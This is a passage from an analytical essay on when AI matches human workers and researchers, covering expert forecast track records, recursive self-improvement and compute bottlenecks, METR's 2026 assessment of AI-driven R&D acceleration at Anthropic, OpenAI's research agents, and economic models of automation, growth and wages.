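HLMI is also a late point from which to start counting, because machines reach it only when they pass people at the last remaining task. The 2016 respondents expected machines to pass people at translation in 2024, truck driving in 2027, retail sales in 2031 and surgery in 2053, and to reach HLMI in 2061. Someone who expects wages and employment to change at cost parity should expect most of the change during the 37 years from 2024 to 2061. Müller and Bostrom's definition, matching a typical human at most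 professions, falls closer to the middle of the process, but machines would also reach that point one profession at a time.

### How much the dates are worth

Most researchers do not reply when AI Impacts contacts them. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that the organisers paid people to respond, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey.

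That reply mainly concerns the survey's questions about risk. Filling the known gaps in the sample would probably make the forecast dates earlier. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to. If Anthropic's staff are typical, these researchers also expect rapid progress.

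Müller and Bostrom's sample probably leaned the other way. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI, which attract people who think it is achievable. The median date among those 72 was 2040, compared with 2050 among the most-cited researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same concern about all surveys of AI researchers, since people who choose the field tend to be optimistic about it. It regards it as a more serious problem that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI correctly.

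There is a track record for narrower tasks. Here is how some of the 2016 forecasts have turned out:

| Task | Forecast for a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | about 2022 | Late: robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent speaker who is not a translator | 2024 | Early: the best systems were overtaking paid translators by then |
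| Write a history essay that gets a high mark at secondary school | 2026 | About three years early, with the chatbots of 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | About 25 years early: DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, and the best human 90 |

These forecasts are medians, so even if they were good, about half of the events would happen earlier than predicted and half later. The direction of the errors is more informative than their number. Researchers' predicted dates were much too late for mathematics, somewhat too late for writing, and too early for a robot that folds shirts.

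Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, experts moved their forecast for HLMI more than a decade earlier and their forecast for full automation of labour nearly five decades earlier. Forecasts that change this much in a year were not well founded, and AI Impacts advises treating the dates as rough estimates. Further revisions might bring the dates closer still, but success in mathematics is little evidence of when machines will do every task. If the last task to be automated is manual, the HLMI date depends on progress in robotics, where the laundry forecast was too early.

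## AI research as the task where matching people may speed up progress

AI research is the task where matching people is most likely to speed up AI progress, because it produces better AI. But most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 doubted that this would lead to a sudden explosion of progress.

### Whether matching people would be enough

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

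Companies now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a version of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". This definition is less demanding than Good's, since a system could design its successor without surpassing people at everything else.

Good's argument does not cover a machine that merely matches people. If a laboratory replaced one of its 1,000 researchers with a machine of equal ability, its research would go no faster. Such machines would make research much faster only if the laboratory could get much more work out of them than out of people, and there are three reasons to think it could.

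The first is copying. Raising and educating a new researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a model takes minutes and requires only chips to run the copy on. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips used to train it can run a great many copies.

The second is speed. A copy that works at ten times human speed can do ten weeks' work in a week. That can be more useful than having ten people work for a week, because some steps in a project have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

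The third is shared learning. When one copy finds out why a kind of training run fails, the laboratory can give every copy the same notes or train the next version on them. But copies also share blind spots, so a hundred of them may all choose the same bad idea when a hundred people would disagree about which one to try.

The first AI to match a single researcher could therefore do the work of a very large research staff. AI Impacts' argument that the first human-level system will already be superhuman is stronger for AI research than for kitchen quotes, because a laboratory can use almost any amount of extra research.

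Even so, machines that design better machines need not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

### What 10,000 extra researchers add

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers adds 10,000 AI copies, each as good as one of them. It now has 11 times the labour. Its output will rise by less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A common way to model this is

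research output = labour^0.4 × computing power^0.6

with both inputs set to 1 at the start. The exponent of 0.4 is an assumption, and it means that 1% more labour adds about 0.4% more output. Here are some results:

| Change at the laboratory | Labour | Computing power for experiments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10,000 copies | × 11 | × 1 | × 2.6 |
| Adds 10,000 copies, which use half its chips | × 11 | × 0.5 | × 1.7 |
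| Adds 100,000 copies | × 101 | × 1 | × 6.3 |
| Adds 10,000 copies and 11 times the chips | × 11 | × 11 | × 11 |

The formula probably overstates the effect of adding labour, because it keeps the exponent at 0.4 however many researchers share the same chips. Suppose instead that a research project takes 100 days, 40 for people's work and 60 for running experiments. With 11 times the labour, the 40 days shrink to 3.6, but the experiments still take 60 because computing power is fixed. The project then takes 63.6 days, so output rises by a factor of only 1.57. Even unlimited labour would raise it by a factor of at most 1.67. In this version the exponent starts at 0.4 but falls to about 0.06 once the copies are at work.

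Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used a decade of data from four AI companies to estimate how easily such companies can substitute labour for computing power. One method implied that they can do so easily. The other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they can hardly do so at all.

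### When the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

A one-off gain of 2.6 times would be valuable, but an intelligence explosion requires each gain to speed up the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, calls this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone makes AI progress accelerate, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The paper distinguishes this from full automation of AI research, which some writers have treated as sufficient for it. It derives the condition for acceleration from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

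A simplified example shows how such a condition works. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the number of researchers' worth of work those chips can do. Better software raises A. The pace at which A grows is then proportional to

A^(a − b)

where a is the labour exponent and b measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, progress gets about 7% faster each time A doubles, and the process feeds on itself. If limited computing power has pushed a down to 0.06, progress gets about 15% slower with each doubling. AI would be improving AI in both cases, but only in the first would there be an explosion.

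This is also where human parity comes in. While people still have to do some of the research, their number does not rise with A, so they hold back the rest. If AI could match them at every research task, it would remove that limit. This is a better argument for the milestone view than any that applies to translators or estimators, but it concerns the last research task that AI learns, and much of the acceleration could come earlier. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed:

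| Share of researchers' work that AI does | Speed-up if experiments take no time | Speed-up if experiments take 60 days in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.12 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.47 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 1.61 times |
| 100% | no limit | 1.67 times |

The last few percentage points make a very large difference in the middle column but almost none in the right-hand column, because there researchers spend nearly all the remaining time waiting for experiments.

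### The AI 2027 ladder and Davidson's model

The best-known forecast that breaks this process into stages is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It has four rungs:

| Rung | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Algorithmic progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
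| Superhuman coder | The best engineers' coding work, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | about 5 times as fast | about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researchers' AI research, faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | about 25 times | about 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best researchers | November 2027 | about 250 times | about 95 years |
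| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best people | around the end of 2027 | – | – |

The dates are calculated from the last two columns. Between the second and third rungs, for example, research speeds up from 25 to 250 times the human pace. At the average of roughly 80 times, 19 years of work takes about three months. If research stayed at five times the human pace, the same step would take almost four years. The short gaps therefore depend on large speed-ups, and both the speed-ups and the human-only times are guesses with very wide ranges.

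Even the lowest rung requires more than human parity, because AI must match the best engineers while also being faster and cheaper. The scenario also allows for steeply diminishing returns to labour. At the lowest rung, its fictional company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four or five times as fast as before.

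The forecasters have since changed their dates and renamed their first milestone, the "superhuman coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's moved by a similar amount, and a later revision changed little. Mid-2028 is still more than a year later than the original scenario's date for the superhuman coder.

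In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He therefore doesn't have to choose a single point at which AI matches people. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI after spending less than a year adapting its work.

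In Davidson's model, AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them as "effective compute" grows, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that doing every task requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them. At a steady tenfold growth a year, that would take four years. In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms along the way, and Davidson's median is about three years. He expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed it.

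Davidson and *AI 2027* agree that AI speeds up research before it can do all of it, and that progress is fast afterwards. Davidson's measure is more useful for someone who wants a warning, because it starts at 20%. It also shows that the disagreement about speed is largely about how much more effective compute AI needs to get from 20% to 100%. At the same growth rate, a 100-fold increase would take half as long as a 10,000-fold increase.

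### Anthropic's progress and METR's investigation

In 2026, AI companies have published a good deal about their own research, but nearly all the figures are self-reported. Anthropic announced in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because when code becomes easier to write, people also write more code of little value. Even so, METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, published a note whose title describes a more than twofold gain in what researchers get done as plausible.

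In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling of its progress at that point. The two findings are compatible because handing over 26% of the work would make research only 1.35 times as fast, even with no time lost to experiments.

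Two months later the estimate was higher. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. The report is the closest thing to an outside check on any company's claims, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

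METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI assistance. If that is right, progress without the assistance would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That explanation had been plausible earlier in the year, when Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had jumped ahead because Anthropic had trained it with more computing power than usual.

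The figure of two depends on the choice of method and data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own reservations: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like an acceleration.

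Adding newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given with its Haiku 5.5 model. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

The most serious weakness is that outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious, noting METR's close ties to the industry and that the findings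 came out just before Anthropic's stock market listing. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models. A company about to sell shares may want investors to believe its research is speeding up, but METR's conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic because it brought a safety threshold closer.

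Whatever the exact figure, the acceleration came before AI matched Anthropic's researchers. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and that fully autonomous contributions were still to come. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. As in translation, the effects began while people were still better at the central part of the job.

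### OpenAI's agents and the problem of judgement

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

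Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports more detailed figures that the company released in November. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. It warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for part of the rise. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them, and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models.

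OpenAI also asked 28 researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. All but one chose the new model. This is a small version of the automated-coder test, and it suggests that, for these researchers, AI has passed human parity as an engineering assistant. However, the choice was hypothetical, and the researchers work for OpenAI.

OpenAI's researchers have begun to describe AI as helping to develop research ideas, but not in every area. Pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring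 still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone runs it at a larger scale.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an independent test in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. These findings fit what OpenAI's researchers reported, though two papers are too few to give a success rate and both models are older than OpenAI's November systems.

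Judgement matters more when computing power is scarce. Suppose one in five experiments gives a useful result for a researcher with good judgement, compared with one in ten for a mediocre researcher. The first gets twice as many useful results from the same chips, whereas another 10,000 mediocre researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. So if chips are the main limit, AI that matches people at coding will speed up progress less than AI that matches them at choosing experiments. This is a good reason for *AI 2027* to treat AI coders and AI researchers as separate milestones.

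AI may not lag behind people in research ideas and judgement for long. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas. A laboratory can also make up for poor judgement by running many small experiments, at least where small runs predict the results of large ones.

### Limits on computing power and slow experiments

METR's findings are also relevant to the other two objections. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

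In the example where experiments take 60 days in every 100, no amount of labour can make research more than 1.67 times as fast. If AI assistance has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, either experiments hold it up less than the example assumes, or AI is also making the experiments more productive, for instance by writing code that uses the chips better or by stopping failed runs sooner. METR's lower estimates would be within the 1.67 limit.

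Anthropic's staff think they have personally sped up far more than the company has. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they are consistent with a twofold acceleration. With a labour exponent of 0.4, even a true twelvefold gain in labour would multiply output by only 2.7, and a low enough exponent would bring that down to two.

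Research on self-improving systems does not settle whether the acceleration will continue. Wen's (2026) survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The studies it covers do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

The people with the most aggressive forecasts expect AI progress to speed up. Mowshowitz puts a doubling in the pace of progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. That scenario's multipliers count only algorithmic progress, so they are not directly comparable with METR's figure. If half of earlier progress came from growing computing power, and that growth has stayed steady, algorithmic progress would have to run three times as fast for the total pace to double. The scenario reaches that threefold speed in January 2027.

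### A threshold based on pace instead of parity

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. The policy ties decisions to the pace of progress, whether or not AI has matched human researchers.

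This is a sensible choice. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

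Anthropic then changed its position within days. On 2 November it warned in a stock market filing that it might be approaching the threshold, and in the 10 November version it said to treat the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which relies on a report by Gizmodo. If Anthropic had been waiting for AI to match its researchers, it would have had no reason to act yet.

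### What would show a break at parity

An acceleration before parity does not rule out a second, larger one at parity. To test whether parity is a milestone, researchers would need monthly figures for the pace of progress, adjusted for computing power, and for the share of research that AI does without help. If parity is a milestone, the pace should change little as that share rises from, say, 50% to 90%, then increase sharply when AI takes over the last tasks. If parity is a point AI passes through, each increase in the share should bring a predictable gain in pace, and the pace at full automation should fit the same curve.

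Research progress can follow a smooth curve and still speed up sharply. If experiments didn't limit the pace, research would go from five to 20 times its old speed as AI's share of the work rose from 80% to 95%. If that took three months, annual figures would show a sudden break, just as match results made steady progress in chess look sudden. It is therefore more useful to compare progress with the curve that earlier data predict than with the previous year's pace.

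Experiments within a laboratory would give a more direct answer. Managers could randomly assign similar projects to people with AI, to AI alone, or to people with last year's AI. As long as people with AI make faster progress than AI alone on the same chips, people still contribute something. When that difference disappears, AI has met a demanding standard for matching researchers, the one chess programs eventually met when they matched people using chess programs. If progress is smooth, the difference should shrink gradually, and the pace of research should not change suddenly when it reaches zero.

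The measure of progress should also come from outside the company. Benchmarks with clear answers are easy to score, but they don't test the choice of questions, which people still seem to do better. In a METR note of August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush instead looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. No company can redact these records, though they arrive late and don't separate AI's contribution from everything else.

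## Economic growth models of partial and complete automation

Faster AI research affects most people only when other firms use what it produces. Economists who model this adoption usually assume that firms compare the costs of machines and workers, rather than switching once the machine matches the worker's quality. The economy's gain then depends on the size of the machine's advantage over the worker.

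### Why switching to a machine adds nothing at first

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard rule. A firm gives a task to machines when

machine's rental price / machine's output ≤ wage / worker's output

Each side is the cost of one unit of the finished task, and cost parity is the point where the two are equal. A machine half as productive as a worker is used for the task if it rents for less than half the wage, while a machine twice as productive is not used if it rents for three times the wage.

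If machines improve gradually, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same. Jones and Tonetti point out that the switch then adds nothing to productivity, because the firm pays the same for the same work. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than people would have. They estimate that in American industries, machines' productivity on a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, with wages and machine rental prices unchanged, a machine that costs the same as a person would take about 23 years to do the task for half of what a person costs.

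The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic.

### So-so automation

Workers, however, lose the task as soon as production switches to machines, before the economy has gained anything. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separate two effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of people's work to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for their work on other tasks that arises because the product is cheaper to make. "So-so" technologies are just good enough to displace people but do not improve productivity enough to create much demand for their work elsewhere.

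Suppose a product costs $100 to make, all of it wages, and a machine takes over a task that accounts for $10. Each unit still needs the same amount of every task, and customers go on spending $100 in total:

| | Machine 5% cheaper than workers | Machine 99% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the task | $9.50 | $0.10 |
| Saving on the whole product | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| Extra output that $100 buys | 0.5% | 11% |
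| Total wages afterwards | $90.45 | $99.89 |

Both machines replace the same workers. The first cuts workers' total pay by almost 10%, while the second creates enough work on the other tasks to make up nearly all of the loss. If lower prices led customers to spend more, total wages would rise. The workers who lost the task may not be the ones who get the new work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's example of a so-so technology is automated customer service, which displaced staff without working very well. GPT-5 was close to a so-so technology on GDPval's tasks, where trying it first saved a firm only about 15%. The same machine saves more where wages are high. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this is why workers seem to have fared better under automation in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

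On this account, a machine slightly cheaper than people is worse for workers than one that is vastly cheaper, as long as there is other work for them to do. Some of that work consists of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and capital costs don't explain, so anything else that lowered labour's share, such as weaker unions, would be counted as automation.

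### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that engineers should aim at something other than matching people. That might be the better approach if machines that barely outperform people benefit workers least. He thinks researchers have pursued imitation since Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950.

Machines that imitate people can replace them. If machines instead do what people can't, people are still needed for the rest of the work and can insist on a share of the earnings. "The Turing Trap" describes an outcome in which machines have replaced most people, who then depend on whoever controls the machines and lack the bargaining power to change this.

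Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating human work creates less value than providing new goods and services. He imagines Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, automating every job of his time, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern medicine, because most economic value since then has come from new goods and services. Similarly, Amazon changed how people find and buy books, while robot cashiers would have saved bookshops only a little money.

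Brynjolfsson argues that imitating people remains tempting because researchers know that a task people do is possible, and managers can put a machine into an existing process and measure the savings. The United States also taxes wages more heavily than capital.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between replacing and augmenting people is vague, little tested and poorly supported by economic history. Amazon, for example, augmented its customers by giving them new abilities, but it replaced the staff of bookshops that closed. The paper also asks why Turing's test should be blamed for an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation.

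Superhuman abilities also don't guarantee that a machine needs people. Chess programs no longer benefit from a human partner. The Daedalus example works only against machines that do routine work and can't invent. Daedalus was an inventor, so machines that could do every job of his time could have done his as well, and they would have gone on to invent new products.

Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power survives these objections. It requires only that employers can manage without people, whichever kind of machine creates more value.

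### What happens when half the tasks become unlimited

How much the remaining human tasks limit output depends on how well other tasks can substitute for them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones act as weak links.

Take a firm with half its workers designing kitchens and half fitting them. Let D be the amount of design work and F the amount of fitting. With equal weights, output is

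Y = [½D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½F^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, the exponents (σ−1)/σ and σ/(σ−1) both equal −1, so

Y = 2 / (1/D + 1/F)

At the start, D, F and Y all equal 1. If software then produces unlimited designs, 1/D falls to zero and Y becomes 2F. With the same fitters, output doubles. If the designers become fitters too, F is 2 and output quadruples. Output can't go higher until something speeds up fitting.

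The formula also shows how much of this gain arrives when the software merely matches the designers. Ignoring the cost of the software:

| Software's design output, compared with the designers' | Total output if designers don't move | Total output if designers become fitters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

Software that only matches the designers it replaces adds nothing to output if they then sit idle. If they move to other work, it delivers a ninth of the possible gain, while software ten times as productive as they were delivers more than three quarters. This is a good reason not to treat human parity as the point where the economic benefits arrive. It is also a reason not to expect much from improvement beyond ten times, since even infinitely productive software would add only another fifth to output.

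The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the general limit. When machines do some tasks without limit and all workers move to the rest, output can rise to (share of tasks left)^(1/(σ−1)) times its original level:

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 22 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
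| 99% | 464 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

Researchers have used values across this whole range, though for somewhat different kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for substitution between capital and labour within an industry, and a study that Jones and Tonetti cite found 0.4 to 0.5. Depending on the value, "weak links" can therefore be a severe limit or hardly a limit at all. In every column, automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first half.

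### Why two centuries of automation produced steady growth

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study how AI might affect economic growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of people's remaining tasks each year. With σ at 0.5 and plenty of capital, the limit on output then rises by about 2% a year. Automation can continue at this rate for centuries without any jump in growth, because people's share of tasks never reaches zero. Jones and Tonetti summarise the 2019 model as showing that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

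Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines and people improve at different rates on each task, and tested it against American data. In the model, if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity from then to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little to growth, because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

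In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Incomes in a real economy will not become infinite, but the result shows that growth in the model speeds up without limit once machines take over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but not the dangers, because damaging a single link, such as the financial system, can cause great harm.

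The simulated dates deserve little trust, and Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. A few weeks before the version with the 2060 date, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cited much slower figures from the same paper, with output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, objects in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that even Jones's fastest scenario has growth of only 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will happen sooner than Jones allows. The two disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and the past two centuries offer little evidence on this because people always had tasks left to do.

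### Wages near full automation

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, a frontier moves up the ranking. Machines do tasks below the frontier exactly as well as people do, and can't do tasks above it at all.

Two things happen to wages as the frontier moves. Output grows, which makes each hour of the remaining human work more valuable. But people also crowd into fewer tasks, which makes their work less scarce. With σ at 0.5 and ten times as much capital as labour, Korinek and Suh's formulas give these results:

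| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

Wages peak when about 70% of tasks are automated, then fall while output is still rising. At 91%, so few tasks need people that some workers take up automated tasks, where they are paid what a machine would cost for the same work. Workers who extrapolated from the first 70% would wrongly expect automation to keep making them richer.

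The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so firms build more of them, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. If firms could build machines instantly, wages would rise until the last task was automated and then collapse at once. If building takes time, wages can fall well before then. The same progress in AI could therefore bring a sudden or gradual end to human work, depending on how fast firms invest.

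In the long run, wages depend mostly on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever, and Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case looks much like the past century. If there is a maximum, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in five, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. Growth in these simulations is around ten times as fast as in the first case. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, and wages collapse but later recover as capital accumulates.

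The complexity of tasks that people can do probably has a maximum, since a human brain can do only so much computation. But a society could still reserve some jobs for people, such as Korinek and Suh's examples of priests and judges, and enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do every task.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from AI that can already do all valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, wages converge to

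computing power needed to replace an hour of work × what that computing power could earn elsewhere

Suppose the computing power needed to replace an hour of bookkeeping could earn $3 elsewhere. No employer would then pay a bookkeeper more than $3 an hour. If replacing an hour of nursing took computing power worth $80, a nurse could still earn up to $80 an hour. The machine can do both jobs, so the nurse's higher wage limit comes from the cost of running the machine rather than from an ability it lacks.

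Workers' share of national income still falls toward zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If total wages stayed at $10 trillion while output rose from $20 trillion to $1,000 trillion, labour's share would fall from 50% to 1%. Workers needn't become poorer, but almost all the new income would go to the owners of computers.

Restrepo expects AI to take over all "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, but thinks it may leave some "supplementary" work to people for good. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, he suggests that much of today's work may never be worth automating because computing power has more important uses. Some people could therefore keep jobs that AI is able to do. Commenting on his paper in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms and point out that his predictions are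 for a world with abundant computing power. While computing power is scarce, firms may not be able to afford to replace people whom AI could match.

### Explosive growth and its critics

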